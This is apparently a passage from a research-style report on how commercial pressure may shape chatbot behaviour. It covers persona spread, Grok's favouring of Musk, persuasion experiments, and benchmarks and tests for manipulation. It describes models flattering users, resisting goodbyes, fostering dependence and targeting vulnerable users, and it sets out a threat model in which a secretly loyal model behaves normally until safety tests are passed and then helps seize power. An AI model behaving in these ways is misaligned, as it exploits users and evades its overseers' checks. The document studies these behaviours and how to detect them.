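
### How a persona could spread without anyone intending it

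Some people extend the comparison with parasites and argue that a pattern of text is what spreads, rather than the model or the persona. A persona that asks its user to share a seed will appear in more conversations than one that doesn't. Over time, the most common personas would be those that happen to get people to copy them. They wouldn't need to plan this, just as a cold virus doesn't plan to spread by making people sneeze. The persona could be entirely friendly, and the company could know nothing about it.

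How far such a pattern spreads depends on how many new cases begin by themselves and how many each case leads to. Suppose that 100 people a week start a relationship with a spiral persona unprompted, and that each case leads on average to 0.5 more. The weekly number of new cases then settles at

100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200.

If OpenAI withdraws the model that starts most of the unprompted cases, and those fall to 10 a week, the total falls to 20. But if each case led to more than one other, the number would keep growing after the withdrawal. These figures are invented, but the decline after August 2025 looks more like the first situation. People were spreading these personas, but probably not fast enough to keep them going without GPT-4o.

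Training may therefore be a simpler explanation for most of it. Mystical writing is common in the text models learn from, and some users respond to it eagerly. A model trained on approval could learn to offer those users such writing, as the small models learned to single out gullible users. If so, the seeds would contribute little.

OpenAI had little to gain from people who post a chatbot's manifestos all day. They are heavy users, but they also take their personas to competitors, and their posts associate ChatGPT with delusion. Lopez raises the possibility that the personas were pursuing goals of their own, such as passing their ideas on to future models. The personas' messages sometimes expressed such goals, but that is weak evidence that a model has them, since these models can write convincingly in almost any character.

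### Loyalty to a company

The #keep4o campaign shows that affection for a model has little to do with affection for its maker. In Wu's data, the most common theme was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could still trust it. One petition demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o".

Yet the protesters seldom talked about leaving. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that people saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so protest was their only way to save it. A few tried to build copies, using the access that OpenAI still sold to programmers. A company can thus keep angry customers for a while because they are attached to something only it can provide, but they are unlikely to recommend the company.

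Brand loyalty could be worth more if the model encouraged it by recommending its maker's products or playing down criticism of the company. If such nudges led one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to buy the $8-a-month plan, they would bring in about $115 million a year, roughly as much as half a million GPT-4o devotees paying $20 a month. The nudges would also attract far less attention, since a slightly biased product comparison upsets few people. A company seeking profit would therefore do better to bias the model slightly for all users than to cultivate a small group of devotees.

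Companies may have a reason to do this and still not do it. A model might favour its maker for innocent reasons, such as being trained on the company's own documentation, and researchers have to test for such a bias by comparing models from different makers. OpenAI says adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and no published evidence shows that they do. An outsider can see whether a sponsored result carries a label, but not whether a commercial relationship has affected the answer above it.

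### Grok and Elon Musk

A model can also favour its owner or the owner's causes. The clearest public examples come from xAI's Grok, which attracted attention several times in 2025 for answers or instructions that seemed to reflect Elon Musk's interests:

| Month | What happened | The explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval |
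| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has promoted, in unrelated conversations | xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt |
| July | Asked for its own view on contentious subjects, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts | xAI said the model had looked for the views of Musk or the company because it had none of its own |
| November | Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James | Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" |

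These incidents differ in how much they reveal about intent. In both February and May, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions. The company says these people acted without permission. That could be true, but its account also shows that one employee could change what a chatbot told millions of people.

The July incident looks more like an accident. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced it by asking Grok for its view on Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search for Musk's posts. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. A model that can identify xAI as its developer and Musk as the company's owner might treat his opinion as the one it should give. xAI responded by changing the prompt.

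Musk's explanation for November is less convincing, because some of the questions simply compared him with someone else. But neither xAI nor anyone else has shown what caused the praise. It could have come from a deliberate instruction, training, or the same kind of inference as in July.

Musk could gain a great deal from a popular chatbot that shared his opinions, whether or not xAI also gained. Grok's flattery of him mostly drew ridicule, and a business choosing between models has little reason to pick one that consults its owner's posts. The incidents show Grok favouring Musk, but none shows that it won him admirers or followers.

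### The argument about secret loyalties

Users noticed Grok's bias because it was crude. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how someone might do the same thing well. They argue that a company's leader, or a small group with access to training, could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing one person's interests. Several things would have to go right for that person:

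1. They would have to change the training without enough colleagues noticing or objecting.
2. The model would have to pass its safety tests, for instance by behaving normally until it had a good opportunity.
3. Businesses, officials or armed forces would have to rely on it.
4. The model would have to recognise its opportunity and act effectively.

Davidson and colleagues add that a secretly loyal model could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. As AI systems take over more of AI development, fewer employees would be in a position to discover the plan. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about a seizure of power. Winning over the public with a trusted chatbot could be part of that, but public support isn't essential if the system controls weapons or government computers.

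This argument is about what is possible. There is no public evidence that any deployed model has a secret loyalty, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful secret loyalty would be hard to find. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into experimental models to practise detecting them, so at least the training step is feasible on a small scale. Doing it secretly at a large company and keeping the model loyal through later training would be much harder.

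The motive would also differ from those discussed so far, because an individual could have reason to proceed even when the company didn't. A company that sells to governments and banks would be ruined if they discovered that its model served someone else. Its shareholders would bear that risk and might gain nothing, while the person the model served could gain enormously. Arguments that reputation keeps companies honest are therefore less reassuring here.

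### Which training methods make models more persuasive

A model doesn't need devoted followers to influence people if it can change their minds in one conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

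Researchers tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. In the simpler one, they fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, they used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

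The table shows the results for open models, along with a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently for its own purposes:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
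| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, so this study gives little support to the popular fear of messages tailored to each person's weaknesses.

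Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of the claims from the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

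The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more evidence may run out of true claims. If so, a model with more knowledge could persuade without losing accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers some support for this. Its chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 models had on average, and 95.7 per cent of them passed the accuracy test. This is only one model, but it shows that persuasion and accuracy need not conflict.

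The method that worked best on open models is almost the same as Chai's, but its reward model predicted whether a user's opinion would change rather than whether they would keep talking. A company that already selects replies for engagement could therefore select them for persuasion by changing what its reward model predicts, if it could measure people's opinions.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o may matter more than either method, because it increased persuasion more and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended it to. The new version dates from 27 March 2025, the day of the update that Lopez suspects set off the spiral personas, and it seems to be the sycophantic version that OpenAI restored a month later. Training on users' approval may have made the model more persuasive as well as more flattering, but the update changed many things, and the experiment tested the model only under instructions to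 persuade.

### From changing minds to changing behaviour

In the first study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on people's survey answers remained after a month, which is substantial but doesn't show that they did anything differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to another website and entered their name and email address.

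People who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. How much a model changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how much it increased signing. Giving people information had worked best for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which let the model mix all the techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

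Opinions also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. A chatbot has to give someone reasons to change their mind, but it may only need to ask at the right moment to get a supporter to act.

### Who would pay for persuasion

Advertisers have the most obvious reason to want persuasive models. Suppose a persuasive conversation leads one extra shopper in 100 to make a purchase that earns the seller $50. Each conversation is then worth up to 50 cents to the seller, or 20 times the 2.5 cents that an advert view on ChatGPT cost after the price fell. Businesses already pay OpenAI for something close to such conversations, in the form of chatbots called Sponsored Agents.

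Political campaigns would value models that change minds and mobilise supporters. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders and political consultants. But campaigns would have trouble getting voters to listen. The participants in these experiments were paid, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes hearing a campaign's chatbot argue about housing policy.

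The companies behind popular chatbots already have an audience, since people ask their models about politics and much else. Persuasive ability and a large audience are therefore worth more together than apart. A campaign can get the ability cheaply by training a small open model, but it can't easily get the audience. If anyone sells political persuasion on a large scale, buyers will mainly be paying for access to users who trust the chatbot for other reasons.

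Governments can also want models that win believers and followers, and may not have to pay for them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer there has a legal reason to shape what its model says. Elsewhere, a government that is also a large customer could quietly pressure a developer.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them reduces its effect, so a buyer of this influence would prefer users not to know. But secrecy also makes the sale riskier for the developer, because its other customers rely on the chatbot's answers. No published evidence shows a major developer selling influence over its chatbot's ordinary answers.

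### When persuading conflicts with agreeing

Training a model to persuade rewards different replies from training it to please. If someone opposes a new railway, a model trained to please will tend to agree with them, while one trained to win support for the railway will argue. Persuasion can shift people most when they start out disagreeing, which is when a model trained to please would give way. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points if they had started out disagreeing.

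A company that depends on return visits therefore has some reason not to sell persuasion. Every argument on a sponsor's behalf risks annoying a user who came for help, and the company could lose years of subscription fees in exchange for a single payment from the sponsor. That reason is weaker when users have no strong preference. Few people care much about dishwasher brands, for example, so a chatbot can steer them towards one without contradicting their beliefs.

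Flattery and persuasion no longer conflict when the aim is to get people to act on what they already think. The petition experiments had the most effect on existing supporters, and a flattering chatbot is well placed to reach them. It can tell a user that they are right about the railway, leave them more certain, and then mention that a petition closes tonight. The user might remember only that the chatbot agreed with them.

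## Testing a model's behaviour from outside

Someone without access to a company's training data or internal messages can still talk to its chatbot and count how often it behaves in particular ways. They first have to decide which behaviours would bring users back without helping them. They then need to test the chatbot with the kinds of user most likely to trigger those behaviours, and compare the results with a baseline, such as an earlier version or another company's model.

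### Behaviours to look for

People who worry that A/B tests select for retention have proposed testing chatbots for ways of keeping users other than being useful. Such a test works best when the most helpful reply differs from the one most likely to keep the user.

| Behaviour | A simple test |
|---|---|
| Needless follow-up questions | Ask questions with short, complete answers and count the replies that end with an offer or a teaser |
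| Resistance to goodbyes | Say goodbye after a few exchanges and see whether the reply lets the user go |
| Discouraging other sources of help | Mention a friend or a doctor and see whether the chatbot supports the contact |
| Hiding ignorance | Ask for facts that nobody could know and count the guesses |
| Favouring the maker's products | Ask for an app that needs a language model and see whose model the chatbot picks |
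| Pushing upgrades | Ask for a feature that the maker charges for and a competitor gives away |
| Shifting a verdict | Describe the same dispute once as a participant and once as an outsider |

Counting a model's follow-up questions takes some judgement. A good doctor would ask follow-up questions about chest pain, so raters who don't know which model wrote a reply should mark only the questions that add nothing. A chatbot could also teach a student slightly less in each session so that the student comes back more often. That would be much harder to detect, because the tester would have to measure what students learn.

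Goodbyes make a clean test because the user has just said they want to leave. An outsider could cheaply copy the automated procedure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which simulates users with delusions, suggests a way to test whether a model discourages users from seeking help elsewhere. One of its simulated users can say, "my friend called but i didn't feel like picking up", and add that they would rather be with the chatbot. A good reply would show interest in the friend.

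Tests of product recommendations need more care, because a business can change the recommendations without retraining the model. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. It largely reproduced the result with a smaller set of models, but found that the instructions no longer had this effect when the user briefly asked for a table. A biased recommendation can therefore come from a sentence in the system prompt, and it may disappear when the user words the question differently.

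### What existing benchmarks measure

Several public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method, cover parts of this list. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Other language models judged the replies. On average, 48 per cent of replies showed the pattern being tested, but the rate was 13 per cent for sycophancy, 29 per cent for favouring the maker's brand and 77 per cent for "user retention".

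The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because DarkBench defines user retention as trying to foster a friendship with the user and tests for it with prompts that ask for friendship. The test would fail a model that politely agrees to be someone's friend but pass one that ends every recipe with a teaser. People who want to measure retention tactics directly therefore consider it a poor proxy. Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download and run, scored 93 per cent, although its maker earns nothing when people who run it themselves come back to it.

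*CogManip*, from June 2026, tests manipulation in 1,000 scenarios of four exchanges each, such as planning a career or choosing a product. GPT-4o plays a user with particular weaknesses. A hidden instruction gives the tested model an objective, and an AI judge reads the model's replies and its private reasoning. The judge scores 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, clearly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as those four but scored lower, so capable models don't have to be manipulative. None of the models flatly denied facts in any of the 13,000 conversations. They used subtler methods, such as excessive praise.

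The hidden objective makes *CogManip* a good test of what a model will do for a business that gives it a goal. It is less useful for showing what the model does by default, which is the behaviour that matters for judging how its developer trained it. A simulated user may also give in more or less easily than a person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) uses real participants instead, planting dark patterns in their conversations and offering them a choice after each one to see whether they follow the chatbot's lead.

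*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful current test of whether a chatbot encourages attachment. A language model plays the user, as one of four adults, such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over up to 12 exchanges, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses affection for it, relies on it for decisions, or does all three. In a control version, the user does none of these. A judge scores each of the chatbot's replies from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user.

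Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations with eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. These are the averages across all versions of the test:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older fast version of Grok | 0.99 |

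One Grok model told a user who was handing over decisions to it, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7". Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies, which suggests that the companies' training choices matter. The scores can't show which choices matter or why the companies made them.

Claude Sonnet 4 assigned these scores and also played the user, so the scores might be biased towards other Claude models. However, a second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order. The judges disagreed about the size of the differences, with the highest score 7.1 times the lowest according to Claude and 2.4 times according to GPT-5.2. In 24 comparisons between one kind of escalation and the control, Claude's scores showed a clear increase in 22 and GPT-5.2's in only 12. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the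 claim that any particular model responds badly to pressure.

### Telling warmth from deference

A tester who treats kind wording as sycophancy will mislabel many good replies. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues showed this in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (September 2026), using Reddit posts where the top commenter judged that the poster had behaved badly. They had a language model rewrite the comments to acknowledge the poster's perspective while still blaming them. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet common measures of social sycophancy, which count features such as validation and positive tone, gave the rewritten comments much higher scores.

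In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting human comments this way also raised their quality ratings by 1.5 points out of 7. The increase was slightly larger among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong, so agreement with the writer wasn't the only reason for the higher ratings. Models' own replies were already fairly receptive, and rewriting them added only 0.13 points.

A better test asks whether the verdict changes when the user has a stake in it. Isley and colleagues gave models each dispute twice, once in the first person and once as a neutral third-person account. A pair scores 1 if the model blames the person more in the neutral account, 0 if it blames them less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. Suppose that in 100 disputes a model is kinder to the user in 15, harsher in 5 and consistent in 80. Its average is

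(15 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.55,

which shows a slight tendency to side with whoever is asking.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no such tendency. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. The results are encouraging for current models, but the test covers only one cue in one kind of dispute. A model that often changes its verdict could also score 0.5 if it does so equally in both directions.

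The method also avoids treating Reddit's judgement as the correct answer. Even when the top comment and the model both blamed the writer, participants disagreed 27 per cent of the time. Some of the gap between chatbots and Reddit that Cheng and colleagues reported may therefore reflect honest disagreement rather than flattery.

Making a model warmer can make it more deferential. When Isley and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When they had each model write its answer first and then soften the wording, the scores hardly moved. At least in this setting, then, a company can make a chatbot friendly without giving up honest verdicts.

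### Why averages miss targeted harm

Williams and colleagues also ran two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the models that had become manipulative when trained on simulated users' approval. The training had often barely changed their scores. The model that had learned to encourage harmful habits only in the vulnerable 2 per cent of users scored no differently from the original model.

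Public tests mostly lack the cues that trigger such behaviour. An AI judge can detect overt harm in conversations like those used in training, but only the developer knows what those conversations looked like, so outside testers have to guess which users to imitate.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Before an update, a chatbot does something harmful in 1 per cent of conversations. Afterwards, it does so in 80 per cent of conversations with the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable, and still in 1 per cent of the rest. The new overall rate is

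0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.6%.

Suppose a tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If *p* is the old rate and *q* the new one, the number of conversations needed with each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)² ≈ 1,100.

Comparing many conversations from each version of the model is feasible, but expensive if people have to read them all. Fewer than ten conversations with each version are enough if all the simulated users are vulnerable. A test set without vulnerable users won't reveal the change, however many conversations it includes.

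A less extreme change makes the difference even larger:

| Harm to vulnerable users after the update | Overall rate | Conversations per version, all users | Conversations per version, vulnerable users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6% | about 1,100 | under 10 |
| 20% | 1.4% | about 12,800 | under 50 |

These figures assume perfect grading. If an AI judge catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, the 1,100 rises to about 5,300, because false alarms obscure the small increase. The tests with vulnerable users are barely affected, since a jump from 1 to 80 per cent is easy to detect even with a mediocre judge.

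The tester doesn't know which vulnerabilities the model responds to, so a sensible start is to run a few dozen conversations with each of many user profiles. One simulated user might be lonely, another convinced of having made a great discovery, and another reluctant to decide anything alone. But testing 20 profiles at the 5 per cent significance threshold gives about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so any profile that raises an alarm needs a second test with new conversations.

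### What the three views predict

Once a tester has suitable behaviours and users, comparing products can help to separate the explanations:

| Comparison | If commercial pressure shapes the model | If usefulness pays better | If flattery is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app and programming interface | More flattery and pressure to stay in the app | No extra pressure in the app | Gaps in either direction |
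| Free plan with adverts and paid plan | More pressure on free users once adverts arrive | Little difference | Differences that depend on the model, not the plan |
| Before and after updates | A gradual rise in whatever keeps people | A fall once users notice a fault | Irregular rises and falls |
| Commercial and non-commercial models | More pressure where revenue depends on use | Little pressure in successful products | Similar flattery in both |

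No single result would settle the matter, because the views overlap and each comparison changes more than one thing at once.

### Consumer app and programming interface

Companies often offer the same model in a consumer app and through a programming interface (API). If an app's need for returning users leads to flattery, the model should flatter users more in the app than through the API.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved in the ChatGPT app and through the API in conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. A language model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller.

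*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chatbot results for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test gave a model two versions of a moral dispute with the roles reversed and counted how often it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API, the largest gap in the study, although Claude carries no adverts. Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode did 19 points worse.

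The two studies give only mixed support to the commercial pressure explanation. Claude and Gemini fit its prediction on this test, but GPT-4o does the opposite in the other study. We would expect such irregular gaps if they were side effects of how companies assemble their apps.

When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts to their API requests, the average gap between app and API across the tests they compared shrank only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may be out of date, and a company may also run a slightly different model in its app. Wang and colleagues had already ruled out several simpler explanations by switching off memory, using fresh accounts and sending each question to both systems within seconds.

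A large difference between test results can have a mundane cause. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of competing chatbots. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's on 90 per cent of items and over Gemini's on 98 per cent. Through the API, both figures were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

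One line that identifies a model can make it favour its maker, even if nobody at the company wanted that. In one study, the consumer version of ChatGPT favoured itself, which could suggest that it was trained to promote itself. But the API version, which often couldn't identify itself, lacked this preference until the researchers added a line saying that it was ChatGPT. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

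A tester can use the same trick on real recommendations by telling a model that a competitor made it and asking again which product to buy. If the model now recommends the competitor's product, the bias probably comes from this general self-preference. If it still recommends its real maker's product, the tester has more reason to suspect the training data or the reward.

### Memory and long conversations

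Testers who use fresh accounts also miss how a model's behaviour changes once it has a user's history. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Giving models this history made four of five more agreeable when they gave personal advice, and a short stored profile of the user had the largest effect. Random text from unrelated conversations also made some models more agreeable.

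A careful tester would compare a new account, an account with a real history, and one with an irrelevant history of the same length. If only the real history makes the model more agreeable, the model is responding to the user. If both histories do, length alone may be the cause. Neither result shows that the company designed memory to flatter people.

### Free and paid plans

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, ChatGPT could show adverts to users on its Free and Go plans but not on its other paid plans. A tester could run the same scripted users on both kinds of account and compare the number of needless follow-ups, the number of product suggestions and the length of conversations.

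The free and paid plans differ in other ways too. People who pay may use ChatGPT for different things, but scripted users remove this problem. Free users may also run out of messages or get a weaker model. A tester can reduce the difference in models by choosing the same one on both plans, but can't be sure that the same name means the same model.

Comparing countries could work better, because OpenAI introduced adverts at different times in different places. Suppose the share of replies to free users that contain needless follow-ups rises from 30 to 42 per cent in countries that have just received adverts, and from 30 to 39 per cent elsewhere. An update for everyone probably explains 9 of the 12 percentage points. Adverts could explain the other 3, but so could something else that changed only in those countries.

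Even finding no difference between free and paying users wouldn't clear the company. If OpenAI trained one model for everyone and adverts influenced that training, both groups would get the same behaviour. Subscription companies also want their customers to return, so the free and paid plans could both encourage attachment, for different reasons.

### Before and after an update

The most convenient comparison is between a model before and after an update, because the company and most of its users stay the same. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much bad behaviour in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The improvement followed months of criticism, which fits the view that concern for their reputation leads companies to correct their faults. It also shows that OpenAI could reduce the behaviour considerably.

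A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. An earlier benchmark tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same 14 opening messages and the same AI judge, they found much more good behaviour than bad. Testing only one version would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

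In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) compared models on real conversations from 18 people who said chatbot use had harmed them. They gave each model part of a conversation, asked for the next reply and checked it for 16 behaviours linked to delusions. The share of replies with delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, was 32 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 16 per cent for GPT-5.4. The share rose and then fell, so it doesn't show a steady drift towards replies that keep people talking, but results from a few versions of one company's models can't rule out selection for such replies.

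Their study also shows how easily a tester can exaggerate an improvement. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was about 35 points lower than GPT-4o's when both models were run on the same conversation histories. The drop appears to be 70 points if GPT-5.4 is instead compared with the original replies, 86 per cent of which showed delusional behaviour. But the researchers had selected those conversations because the replies were bad. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, yet its rate was only 50 per cent when the researchers ran it again. Anyone who tests a new model on an old model's worst conversations should always rerun the old model too.

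Short tests can make a model look safer than it is. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before conversations in which a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent. People who talk to a chatbot every night have long histories like this, which most benchmark users lack.

### Commercial and non-commercial models

Flourish, the wellness app that never pressured users to stay, is the best available contrast with commercial companion apps. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time of the study. This fits the explanation that apps pressure users to stay for commercial reasons, but Flourish's users want help with their well-being and may prefer a calmer character.

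Among the other five apps, the link between advertising and manipulation was inconsistent. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which carried adverts, replied manipulatively to an average of 43 per cent of goodbyes, compared with 29 per cent for Replika and Character.ai, which had none. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five. With so few apps, one company's choice of characters can change the comparison.

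Among general-purpose chatbots, there was no clear link between selling adverts and encouraging attachment either. Google's and xAI's models encouraged attachment most in the test by Singh and colleagues, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no official documentation of paid adverts inside the Gemini app or Grok. Models from OpenAI, which did sell adverts, ranked in the middle. However, the OpenAI models tested predate its advertising business, and a company can want attached users for other reasons.

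Open research models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which became sycophantic without feedback from product users, are better controls for flattery. But they are smaller than commercial models and were trained partly on those models' answers, so any difference in flattery would be hard to interpret.

Comparisons like these can show that a model pressures certain users, and sometimes that a particular update made the pressure worse, but they rarely reveal the developer's motive. Suppose that after an update, a chatbot starts begging dependent users to stay, but only in its app. The conversations would look the same whether an executive had set a target for daily minutes of use or the model had learned the habit from thumbs-up clicks that nobody examined.

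## Finding evidence inside the company

A company's records and staff can provide evidence that no one can get by talking to its chatbot. Staff know which figures their managers watch, why the company released one version over another, and which scores it used in training. The company can also retrain a model with one reward removed and see what changes, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

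### Targets and dashboards

Usage targets, like the one in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo, are the weakest evidence among these records because staff can meet them without changing the model. They are stronger evidence when they apply to the people who train the model. An investigator would want to know whether return visits count in those people's performance reviews, and whether the dashboard they use to compare training runs shows retention alongside accuracy.

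Looking at what the company doesn't track also helps. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI says it had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process for approving a release. That process already included usage patterns. If a company checks retention before every launch but studies dependence only occasionally, its staff will usually know when a change drives users away, but not when it makes them dependent.

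### Launch decisions

A launch record is more informative because it can show what a company did when its aims conflicted. The most useful cases are those where a new version raised usage but someone warned about its behaviour, as with HH. A single decision to launch despite such a warning could be an honest mistake. For example, OpenAI had good test results for HH, and only the "subjective flags" of its expert testers weighed against launching it.

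A pattern across many releases would be harder to excuse than a single decision. Suppose a company's testers flagged 20 versions of a model as too flattering over two years. The company released eight of the ten that had raised user retention, but only two of the ten that had not. If the warnings were equally serious, the company probably gave them less weight when a version raised retention.

A company could also check whether its A/B tests had selected for flattery without anyone noticing. It would run every past candidate, released or rejected, through the same flattery test and compare each released version with the other candidates in its A/B test. In the earlier invented example, the winner of five candidates was on average 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the group. The company would need about 50 such releases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.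 Companies that update their products constantly could collect 50 fairly quickly, if they kept the losing candidates.

### Reward signals and their weights

The list of reward signals shows what training favoured, whatever anyone intended. An investigator would first ask what each reward model predicts. One that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes measures engagement, but one labelled "user satisfaction" could predict an immediate click or a survey response a month later. A signal for persuasion might predict a purchase or a change of opinion. A reward for loyalty might appear in grading instructions that mention the company, its products or its owner.

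The weights can be misleading on their own. Training compares different answers to the same question, so a signal that gives them all nearly the same score has little influence, however large its weight. If the signals are independent, each one's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. In an invented example:

- quality: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- user approval: 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030

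User approval has only a tenth of the weight here but more influence on which answer ranks highest. This could happen if most of a model's answers were already good, so their quality scores barely differed. An investigator would therefore need to see the scores as well as the weights.

Investigators could also test a reward model directly by having it score pairs of answers that differ in one respect. In one pair, the answers might be identical except that one ends with a teaser about what the chatbot could say next. In another, one answer might praise the company's product and the other might give the same praise to a competitor's equivalent. If the reward model scored the answer with the teaser higher in 900 of 1,000 pairs, training on its scores would push the chatbot towards teasers. Other training signals might outweigh those scores, so investigators would also have to examine the trained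 chatbot.

### Training with and without the user signal

A controlled comparison provides the strongest evidence because it shows what a signal did to the model. For a thumbs-up signal, a company could proceed like this:

1. Take one fine-tuned model and fix the questions, the amount of training and everything else that might differ.
2. Train one set of copies with all the usual reward signals.
3. Train a second set without the thumbs-up signal.
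4. Train a third set with the thumbs-up scores shuffled among the answers, so that they vary as much as before but no longer reflect what users liked.
5. Train at least three copies in each set, because two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently.
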